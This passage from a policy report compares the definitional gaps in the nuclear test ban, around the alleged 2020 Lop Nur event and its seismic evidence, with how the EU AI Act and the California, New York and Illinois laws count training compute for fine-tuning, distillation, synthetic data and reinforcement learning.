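The estimate of 110 to 220 tons also agrees with the "hundreds of tons" in DiNanno's speech only if China muffled the explosion, which the seismic signal cannot establish. A small unmuffled blast and a larger muffled one could produce the same magnitude at a distant station. Officials may have other intelligence about muffling, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether they did.

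### Satellite images and the earthquake catalogue

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March 2020 and from 25 June, three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, even around a tunnel where analysts have since noted a good deal of activity. They did not treat this as evidence for China's denial, because the site is large, the test could have taken place elsewhere in it, and a deep explosion in a cavity might leave no mark visible in satellite images.

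They also searched public databases and found one earthquake that day, a magnitude 4.1 about 200 kilometers from the site at 6:38 p.m. local time. It was not the event Yeaw described, because it happened 80 minutes later and was much stronger.

The treaty organization's reviewed catalogue lists the same earthquake, with a magnitude of 3.87, and no other event in the region that day. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that the catalogue is complete there only down to about magnitude 4, so it could have missed smaller events. He searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June for weaker signals resembling those of known earlier events and found 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June.

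Twenty of the 30 events occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested to Kitov that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. His program produced the list automatically, and analysts would still have to confirm each event. But the result weakens two common arguments: that a missing catalogue entry shows nothing happened, and that a small event in this region is suspicious in itself.

PISM says the United States could be honestly mistaken. The CIA at first took a 1997 earthquake for a Russian test, and a large detonation of conventional explosives at Lop Nur could also look nuclear from a distance. PISM still infers that American confidence must be high, because members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed the accusation. Their silence is weak evidence, since they may have had little reason to challenge a classified finding in public.

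### Was it nuclear, and would it count as an explosion?

The public argument mixes a factual question, whether an event released nuclear energy from a growing chain reaction, with a legal one, whether the treaty's word "explosion" covers very small releases of this kind. For example, when NPR asked about the American charge, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, replied that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia might think it permits small chain reactions (NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026)).

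Whether the event of 22 June 2020 was a nuclear explosion depends almost entirely on the facts, rather than on how the term is defined. Even the lowest estimate in the table, 5.4 tons, is about 30,000 times the largest yield of the Los Alamos hydronuclear experiments. If nuclear reactions released that much energy, the event was an explosion in the ordinary sense of the word, even without the zero-yield reading. A yield of 5.4 tons would have been under the 10 tons that Russia once wanted the treaty to allow, but Russia gave up that allowance in 1996.

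China might instead have conducted a hydronuclear experiment that day. Liang notes that its military value would have been limited, mainly to safety questions, checks on computer models and some simple weapon designs. Such an experiment would not explain the seismic signal, though, because its nuclear yield would be tiny and it would use kilograms of chemical explosive rather than tons. The signal would therefore not be evidence that the experiment took place.

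The legal question matters more for the charges against Russia, because a "supercritical" test could have a yield of one gram or a hundred tons. If the Russian tests were among the smallest, the accusation is correct only under the zero-yield reading. Russia's official statements of 1996 and 2000 support that reading.

Russia and China both deny having conducted small supercritical tests, and both profess support for a test ban or their own moratoria. Neither has answered the accusations by arguing that such tests are lawful. The United States still uses criticality as the standard for its accusations. None of the three has publicly changed its reading of zero yield in these exchanges, including after Trump's order.

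DiNanno also said that the Chinese military hid its tests because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". If he is right, China accepts the same prohibition and knowingly broke it. Secrecy alone would not show this, because armies also conceal lawful weapons work. The United States kept the Los Alamos experiments secret even though its own officials had decided that they were not tests.

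Rodgers and Bermudez blame part of the dispute on the missing definition and call zero yield "more of a political distinction than a purely technical one". The distinction is clear enough in physics, because a chain reaction either grows or dies out. However, outsiders cannot observe which happened. A written definition would stop a government from defending a small test as permitted, but it would not have helped anyone identify the 2020 signal.

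Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told NPR that China might specify yields of a few hundred tons because a failed safety test can reach that size. An American safety test did so in December 1957, when Coulomb-C unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and crews had to evacuate part of the Nevada site. The 1974 treaty came with an understanding that excused one or two slight overshoots of its yield limit a year. The 1996 treaty has no similar allowance, so a failed safety test that produced a nuclear yield would violate it even if the designers had expected none.

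### What the monitoring network can detect

Floyd put the network's capability at about 500 tons, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This is a cautious figure for identifying a test, and the network often records much smaller events, as it did in 2020. The table compares the 500-ton figure with the yields at issue.

| Yield | Amount (TNT) | How many times smaller than 500 tons |
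|---|---|---|
| Stated capability of the network | 500 tons | 1 |
| Event of 22 June 2020, if an unmuffled explosion (Kazakhstan formula) | 5.4 tons | 93 |
| Upper end of hydronuclear experiments for the National Research Council | 100 kg | 5,000 |
| Allowance that the United States sought in 1994 | 1.8 kg | 280,000 |
| Largest Los Alamos hydronuclear experiment | 180 g | 2.8 million |

Detection can be much better at a known test site because seismologists can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions there, which helps them pick out a weak event from the background noise. Péczeli and Goodwin, two Livermore laboratory experts whom Liang cites, wrote in 2020 that this might reveal explosions of a few tons or less. The method works best close to an earlier test, so a country could make it less useful by choosing a new location. Even a few tons is more than ten thousand times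 the largest Los Alamos yield.

Better seismometers could not distinguish a hydronuclear experiment of 180 grams from a subcritical experiment, because in both the chemical explosive releases more energy than the nuclear reactions. The hydronuclear experiment is forbidden, although the subcritical one is allowed on the American reading. Someone would have to measure neutrons or gamma rays near the device to tell them apart.

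Floyd pointed out in both statements that the treaty provides ways to deal with smaller explosions, but only once it is in force. Inspectors could then look for radioactive traces at a suspected site, but they would be more likely to detect a test of many tons than a chain reaction with a yield of a few grams in a sealed vessel.

### The Nevada tunnel experiment

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large chemical explosion in a tunnel at its Nevada site to learn how to recognize muffled nuclear tests. NNSA (2026) described it as a non-nuclear experiment to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. American officials linked it directly to the accusation against China, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*.

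Matthew Napoli, a senior official at the NNSA, said that crews had prepared a very large cavity about 300 meters underground and lowered the explosive into it. They recorded the blast with seismometers, accelerometers, and electromagnetic and infrasound sensors, and released radioactive tracers to study how gas might escape. The United States will use the measurements to check the computer models and algorithms it uses to look for hidden tests.

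The experiment used no nuclear explosive, so it was lawful under every reading of the test ban. It also shows why the 2020 signal is hard to interpret, since a foreign seismologist with only a faint recording of the Nevada blast might struggle to distinguish it from a muffled nuclear test. Rodgers and Bermudez had suggested months earlier that China might have carried out a cavity experiment in 2020 for the same purpose, to learn what a hidden test looks like. They meant an experiment with a nuclear device, but a chemical charge would produce a similar seismic signal without breaking any commitment.

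They also speculated that similar American experiments between 2021 and 2023 had helped officials better understand the 2020 data, which would explain why DiNanno's statement was more certain than earlier compliance reports. The administration has not published an analysis that would confirm this.

### Proposals for openness at test sites

Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the five nuclear powers agree on a definition of nuclear testing and let each other visit Novaya Zemlya, Lop Nur and the Nevada site. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, wants technical talks with Russia and China on voluntary measures to detect and deter very small tests. He argues that the United States does not need to resume testing and that doing so would lead other countries to test.

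If the Trump administration insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez would prefer an agreement that permits explosions below perhaps 500 tons, with monitoring. The US Defense Department favored that limit in 1995. It roughly matches what the network can identify, which would make large violations easier to catch. However, a muffled test well above 500 tons might still be mistaken for a permitted one.

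Proponents of a 500-ton limit concede that it "might slightly weaken" the norm against testing, but the effect would probably be larger. According to the National Research Council's review, tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help a country improve its implosion designs and try out compact weapons. The limit would make some of those tests lawful. It would also help China more than the United States, which already has far more test data.

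The United States and China have begun to discuss visits to each other's nuclear sites, which would leave the test ban's prohibition unchanged. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported in October 2026 that officials had held informal, preliminary talks, mostly on the sidelines of meetings of the five nuclear powers. One source said China had raised the idea first. The officials discussed visits to weapons laboratories, and the United States was open to discussing test sites as well.

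Visitors without instruments could inspect tunnels and equipment and ask about construction seen in satellite images. If the host allowed neutron or gamma-ray detectors near an experiment, visitors could also check whether it stayed subcritical, but the host would risk revealing something about its weapons. A visit now would be unlikely to settle what happened in 2020, since more than six years have passed and nobody has established exactly where the signal came from.

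Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping did not discuss site visits when they met in September 2026, according to a US official quoted by CNN. Xi also gave no sign of being open to a three-way arms control agreement with Russia. On 12 November the US government said China had agreed on the importance of talks between the leaders to advance "denuclearisation", according to CNA's *US says China agreed importance of leader-level talks to advance denuclearisation* (2026). The announcement followed a call between the two countries' foreign ministers ahead of further meetings between Trump and Xi.

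## How laws came to count training compute, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early call to stop large training runs did not define its central term, just as the test ban did not define "nuclear explosion". The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 signed by more than 31,000 people, asked all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest language model, eight days earlier.

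The signatories gave no measure of power. They could have meant the amount of computation, test results, or the harm a model could do, and a model may exceed GPT-4 on one of these but not another. Nobody can test a model's abilities before training it, so a laboratory would also have had to predict whether its next run would be forbidden. The Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might one day agree to limit how fast "compute used for creating new models" grows, but did not use compute to define the pause. The lack of a definition had no legal effect because the letter was not binding.

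### Numbers that trigger duties

Officials and legislators soon turned to computation, which a developer can estimate in advance. Training takes so much planning, including reserving computers, that developers can know before a run ends whether it will pass a threshold, according to a recital of the EU's AI Act reproduced in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

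President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the federal government, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the AI policy database AGORA lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

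The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has a threshold ten times lower. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "systemic risk" unless its provider, the company that puts it on the market, shows otherwise. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. DeepSeek-V3, pre-trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below both thresholds.

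Under all of these thresholds, a developer may train a model of any size if it carries out the duties that apply at that size. The EU's duties also depend on a company placing the model on the market, although it may have to notify the Commission during training. A ban would have to apply to the training itself, including runs that produce models the developer never releases.

New York's law comes closest to a prohibition. From 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a model above the state's threshold unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A company unsure whether the law covers it can file anyway. Under a ban, that company might not know whether it may train the model at all, so wording that works for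 these laws may be too loose for a prohibition.

### What the European Commission adds up

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. One of its recitals extends this to activities meant to improve a model before its release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. In July 2025 the Commission, which enforces these duties, published guidelines explaining what the phrase covers. It decided that a complete list was impossible and adopted a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities. This always includes computation that directly changes the parameters.

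If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must count the computation used to generate that data, including examples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data adds nothing to the total, because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. Two developers could therefore train identical models on the same text but report different totals if one generated the text privately and the other found it online.

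Distillation gets more lenient treatment. The provider need not count the computation that trained the parent model, the one whose outputs the new model learns from. DeepSeek-V3 again shows how much this leaves out. At two operations per token for each of its 37 billion active parameters, writing a trillion tokens takes

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 7.4 × 10²² FLOP.

A company that trained a small model on this text and kept the text private would count those operations and its own training run, but not DeepSeek's pre-training. The pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 45 times as much, and the text would not exist without it.

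The Commission excludes several other costs:

- tests that only measure a model;
- research that helps only through what the staff learn from it;
- failed experiments in generating data;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning.

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts because the training changes the model's parameters. Compute used to generate the model's attempts should count too, since the attempts are private data that the model then learns from. The Commission does not address compute used to score the attempts with a reward model, but it probably counts under the Commission's general rule.

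Providers may calculate the total in either of two ways. They can count the operations from the model's design, and for certain models the Commission accepts the usual six operations per parameter and token. Or they can work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip in FLOP per second and U the share of that speed the run achieves. One of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours at a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. With U at 50 percent, that makes about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgement.

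### When another company continues the training

The Commission considers a model to begin with its "large pre-training run", which may follow smaller experiments. It treats everything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, as work on the same model. A provider therefore cannot stay under a threshold by dividing one run into stages.

The guidelines set a different rule for a separate company that modifies the model. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indication of such a change is that the company's own training uses more than one third of the computation that trained the original. Few modifications were that large in 2025, and the Commission called the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

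The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same additional data takes more computation with a larger model. A fixed amount would have treated a modest change to a very large model as more serious than a thorough reworking of a small one. The Commission says it expects a significant change at one third, but it offers no measurements to support that figure over a tenth or a half.

If a company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the limit is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video.

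The fraction is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, describes it as a general presumption, with "significant change" open to case-by-case assessment. The guidelines are also not binding. The EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but no body can yet do so for the test ban.

### The American state laws

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*). The law applies to "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and then Illinois followed the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

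New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts computation for the original run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The Illinois Senate's version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same words, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports a matching definition in the enacted law.

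New York's law defines sixteen terms, including "deploy" and "model weight", but not "training" or "fine-tuning". Its counting rule does not name continued pre-training, which almost certainly counts as a material modification, or as fine-tuning in a broad sense. An earlier California bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of an already trained model, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. That definition would include continued pre-training of any length.

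The first version of New York's law covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and also models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million, according to JD Supra's summary. A company could not escape the law by training a cheap copy of a covered model. The amended law has no distillation clause, and neither does the Senate's version of the Illinois law. On the most natural reading, a distilled model is now covered only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither text has a rule on whether operations used to generate synthetic data count toward that total.

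The table compares what counts towards each threshold when the original developer does all the work. The EU column refers to the 10²⁵ threshold.

| Computation | EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | counted | counted | counted | counted |
| Continued pre-training | counted | counted, as a modification | counted, as a material modification | counted, as a material modification |
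| Fine-tuning | counted | counted | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning | counted, but not the training of reward models | counted, as a modification | counted | counted |
| Distillation (the parent's training) | not counted | unclear | unclear, probably not counted | unclear, probably not counted |
| Synthetic data | counted if private, not counted if public | unclear | unclear | unclear |

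The laws agree most closely on counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by the original developer, even though neither is part of the single long run that people usually picture. Many developers have begun moving computation from pre-training into reinforcement learning, but they cannot stay under a threshold that way.

New York's law also does not count a government that trains its own model as a frontier developer, because its definition of a "person" covers companies and other nongovernmental organizations. It exempts accredited colleges in the state for academic research. A treaty between countries could not leave out governments in the same way, since their own training runs would be among the things it most needed to cover.

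### The same addition by two companies

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, sells access to it in the EU, and later adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The total is

9 × 10²⁴ + 2 × 10²⁴ = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is above the EU's threshold. The AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will pass 10²⁵, which may be before the extra training starts. The permitted margin of error matters here. If the developer had made an honest estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴, the true total would be only 16 percent higher, within the 30 percent that the Commission accepts, and the developer would not have known to notify anyone.

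Now suppose that an unconnected company obtains the original model and does the same training. The company has used 2 × 10²⁴, less than one third of the original 9 × 10²⁴, so by the Commission's criterion it does not become a provider. The first developer's model remains at 9 × 10²⁴. The finished product is the same as before, but probably nobody has the duties for systemic risk. The Commission could still find that the change was significant, or designate the model because of its abilities.

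The result would reverse if the company could not find out or estimate how much computation the original took. It would then have to use the substitute limit, one third of 10²³ FLOP. Its addition is 60 times that amount, so it would become a provider, with at least the ordinary duties to document its changes, respect copyright and summarize its training data.

If the company added more, say 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would pass the one-third mark and become a provider. The Commission requires providers that build on existing weights to count the computation used to produce those weights, so the total would be 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model would be presumed to have systemic risk.

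Several companies could also modify a model in sequence. If three companies each added 30 percent to the training compute of the model they received, the total would grow from 9 × 10²⁴ to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold, without any company adding more than one third to the model it received. The guidelines refer to the "original model", which could mean either the model each company received or the first model in the chain. If it means the first model, the second and third companies would pass the one-third limit, because their additions equal 39 and 51 percent of that model's compute.

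All these models fall far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the US state laws. If every figure were ten times larger, the first developer would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and come under those laws. The second company would have a good defense in New York. Its modified model may be a frontier model, but a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold, and this company would have used only 2 × 10²⁵. The Illinois law is less clear because it covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which might include the computation used to train the earlier model.

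Companies that split a run on purpose would have a harder time arguing that its parts should be counted separately. New York and Illinois count a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, and the Commission attributes training to the original provider when another company does it on that provider's behalf. Applying these rules requires showing that the companies coordinated. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions didn't require such proof because it grouped explosions by time and distance, regardless of who planned them.

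### Objections and revisions

The main objection to all these thresholds is that computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Commission partly agrees, calling training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It defends the measure as a single number that combines model size with the amount of training data and is fairly easy for companies to estimate. It may consider test results in future, and the AI Act allows it to change the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve.

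It also allows judgement to override the compute figure. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP may argue that it does not match the most advanced models, but not that safeguards have made it harmless. These exceptions make the rules fairer but harder to predict. DLA Piper's lawyers note that the Commission has broad leeway to decide which models count as the most advanced, a group that will change over time.

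The Commission did raise one threshold after a public consultation in the spring of 2025. Its draft had treated models as general-purpose from 10²² FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, and the final guidelines put the level at 10²³. The draft figure was based partly on smaller models from universities and non-profit researchers, which the Commission decided did not represent what the law was meant to cover. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties with fines, though providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

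New York's 2026 amendments simplified its law by dropping the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes. The first version had based that cost on a model's "final training run", priced at average cloud rates (New York State Senate), which left room for disputes about which run was final. The new wording avoids those disputes but does not cover cheap copies of powerful models.

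The federal government has meanwhile returned to judging models by what they can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision, and a voluntary arrangement set out in the Federal Register lets developers request one for models still under development. Such tests could identify a dangerous distilled model that compute thresholds would miss. But they can only be run on a model that already exists, so a developer cannot use them to find out before a training run whether it may go ahead. Because the standard is classified, companies also cannot check for themselves whether their models are covered.

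## Fine-tuning, continued pre-training and reinforcement learning since 2024

When legislators chose the first compute thresholds, nearly all the computation behind a language model went into one long pre-training run. OpenAI made much of its progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 by increasing pre-training about a millionfold, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers have since turned to training existing models further, especially with reinforcement learning. Several companies may now contribute to one model, and part of the training computation produces text without changing the model's parameters. This makes it harder to say how large a training run was or when it ended.

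### Pre-training and continued pre-training

Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, used only about 2,000 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 chip-hours of pre-training, 119,000 of training to handle longer texts, and 5,000 of post-training. Pre-training took 96 percent of the total and post-training less than 0.2 percent. If the chips did the same amount of arithmetic per hour throughout, the two later stages took about 1.5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

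The stage that trains a model on longer texts could count as the end of pre-training or as continued pre-training. The label hardly matters when one company does all the training, but another company often takes over at this point. The software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large body of text that was mostly code, then on longer passages, then briefly fine-tuned it on selected coding tasks, and then used reinforcement learning. Cursor calls the first three phases "continued pretraining", although the third is fine-tuning by the usual definition.

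Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, give a much fuller account of the computation. Their employer, the information company Thomson Reuters, started with Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and trained it further to do legal, tax and journalistic work, using at most 368 chips at a time. The table groups the figures for Thomson-1.0-Large, the larger of the two resulting models. Preference tuning is a kind of fine-tuning that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

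| Stage | Computation (FLOP) | Share of reported total |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 2.5 × 10²³ | 54% |
| Preference tuning | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, except scoring | 1.8 × 10²³ | 39% |
| Scoring of attempts by other models | 2.6 × 10²² | 6% |
| Total | 4.6 × 10²³ | 100% |

The total leaves out the training of Qwen3.5 itself. That model uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so pre-training it on a trillion tokens would take

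6 × (17 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

All the training Thomson Reuters added therefore took as much compute as pre-training on about 4.5 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues compare only this compute, 4.6 × 10²³ operations, with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, leaving out the compute used to train Qwen. Their conclusion that the model falls below the threshold probably holds even with Qwen's training included, because the total would reach 10²⁵ only if Qwen's developer had pre-trained on more than 90 trillion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used.

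The total also depends on how close the chips came to their peak speed. Chen and colleagues estimated this from measurements on their smaller model, and assumed 85 percent for continued pre-training. If they had assumed 30 percent for every stage, the same chip-hours would have given about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the published total.

### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Until about September 2024, most language models took roughly a hundred times as much computation to pre-train as to post-train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the computation behind AI models. New techniques then let developers use much more reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let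 a developer cut pre-training computation tenfold without losing performance.

In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer that spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer post-training. Post-training's share of spending rises from 1 to 9 percent, but the total falls by almost 90 percent.

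This is Epoch AI's main explanation for why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published either figure. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but a larger model takes more time and computation to run through its practice tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's total use of computation did not fall, since its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments.

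The saving could take a model below a legal threshold. A comment in the online discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies that GPT-4.5's pre-training took between 3 and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A tenfold reduction would bring that to between 3 and 6 × 10²⁵, below the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. Both numbers are guesses from outside OpenAI, but they illustrate how a new model could fall below a fixed compute threshold while performing as well as an older model that exceeded it.

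Later evidence suggests that reinforcement learning's share of computation should grow with the budget. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for models with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for models with 680 million. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, so these percentages may not apply to them.

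Individual runs of reinforcement learning have also become large. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports a 2025 experiment that trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours, twenty times what DeepSeek had reported for all of V3's post-training.

Developers also repeat post-training more often than pre-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes how its developers spent about nine days on post-training and ran each stage several times with different settings, because nobody can yet predict which settings will work best. If a company runs a stage ten times and releases only the best result, it has used ten times as much computation on that stage as went into the released model.

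### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle of attempts, scoring and updates.

The developer gives the model a task, such as a mathematics problem, and has it make several attempts, each producing a different answer. In Thomson's later training, the model planned legal research, searched databases and wrote a report, and one attempt could last up to an hour.

A program can score the attempts if the task has a checkable answer. For legal reports, Chen and colleagues mostly used other language models as judges. The judges broke each report into claims and checked whether the cited documents supported them, so scoring each attempt took several more model runs.

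The update depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same task. Chen and colleagues calculate its advantage,

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the attempt's score, m the average score in the group and s the standard deviation. Suppose that one of four attempts succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the successful answer more likely and the failures less likely. If all four attempts receive the same score, every advantage is zero. The developer has then paid for four attempts and their scoring without changing the model.

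The updated model then produces new attempts. In practice the steps overlap, because chips would otherwise sit idle until the slowest attempt finished. Chen and colleagues let one group of chips generate attempts while another updated the parameters, so an attempt could come from a version of the model up to five updates old.

### What a count of operations includes

For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on one takes about 6N. If the developer trains on every token the model generates, each token takes about 8N operations in total. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use this figure to estimate the compute for their own experiments.

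Developers often generate more than they train on. If a developer has the model make four attempts of equal length and trains only on the best, it generates four tokens for each token of training. The total is

4 × 2N + 6N = 14N,

of which the updates account for 6N, or 43 percent. More generally, if the model generates g tokens for each one trained on, a rule that counts only updates records a share of 3/(g + 3). The share is smaller still if a judge model of the same size reads every attempt, at 2N per token.

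| Tokens generated per token trained on | Total without a judge | Share from updates | Total with a judge | Share from updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8N | 75% | 10N | 60% |
| 4 | 14N | 43% | 22N | 27% |
| 16 | 38N | 16% | 70N | 9% |

If a reinforcement learning stage used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, generated four tokens for each one it trained on, and had no judge model, a record that left out the compute used to generate attempts would show 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. New York's law, unlike the European Commission's guidelines, does not specify whether that compute counts.

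Two careful developers can also measure computation differently. Song and colleagues multiply the number of tokens by the operations per token. Their estimate omits unused attempts, work lost to restarts, tests of the model, and the extra arithmetic that long texts require. Chen and colleagues start from the time chips were in use, so their total includes work wasted during that time. It also includes the computation used by the judges, which was 13 percent of the computation for reinforcement learning.

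### How much capability post-training adds

Thomson gives some idea of how much a company can improve a finished model. On Chen and colleagues' full set of tests, Qwen3.5 averaged 73.0 and Thomson averaged 78.5. On a public test of long legal tasks, Qwen3.5 scored 70.6 and Thomson scored 85.7. The added training took about a seventh of the computation that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The final run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million. Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as worth up to seven months of progress at the leading companies.

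That comparison comes from the model's developer, which also wrote many of the tests. The average on seven public legal tests rose from 63.2 to 69.6, so the gain does not depend only on the developer's private tests. However, the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Because more than half of the computation went into continued pre-training, the final scores cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

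Much less training can change how a model behaves. Before the main project, Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London modified Qwen3.5 to fit their own statement of values. This took 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thousandth of Thomson's later training. The model's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8. Its average score across all other tests barely changed. The training therefore affected what the model would say more than what it could do, but both matter if the aim is to prevent harm.

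*Composition-RL* (2026) reports an experiment that better isolates reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained a model on an existing set of mathematics problems, then on harder problems that each combined two of the originals. The second stage improved the model's result on a mathematics competition by 9.7 percent and on a broad test of academic knowledge by 5.2 percent. A third stage with still longer combinations added another 2.0 percent overall. The researchers could have stopped after any stage and had a usable model, and they needed no new source problems to continue.

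These gains eventually level off. In the 100,000-hour experiment, performance followed an S-shaped curve, and the researchers could predict the second half of the run from the first. Larger models plateaued at higher levels. Shen and colleagues likewise found that models with better pre-training had higher ceilings for reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore replace some pre-training with reinforcement learning, but a weak starting model limits how much.

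The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning produced impressive gains mainly because developers had used so little of it before. Increasing it from 1 to 10 percent of a budget adds little to the total, whereas another tenfold increase would double the budget. On this view, the shift away from pre-training is partly temporary. Epoch AI also expected in 2025 that the fastest growth in post-training could not last much more than a year. Even if both are right, the computation is no easier to delimit, because a larger reinforcement learning stage also involves more generated text and more scoring.

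### Stages as a convention

Song and colleagues argue that the division into stages is not fundamental. Pre-training, fine-tuning and suitable forms of reinforcement learning can all use the same rule, which makes certain tokens more likely:

L = −(1/T) Σ w log p,

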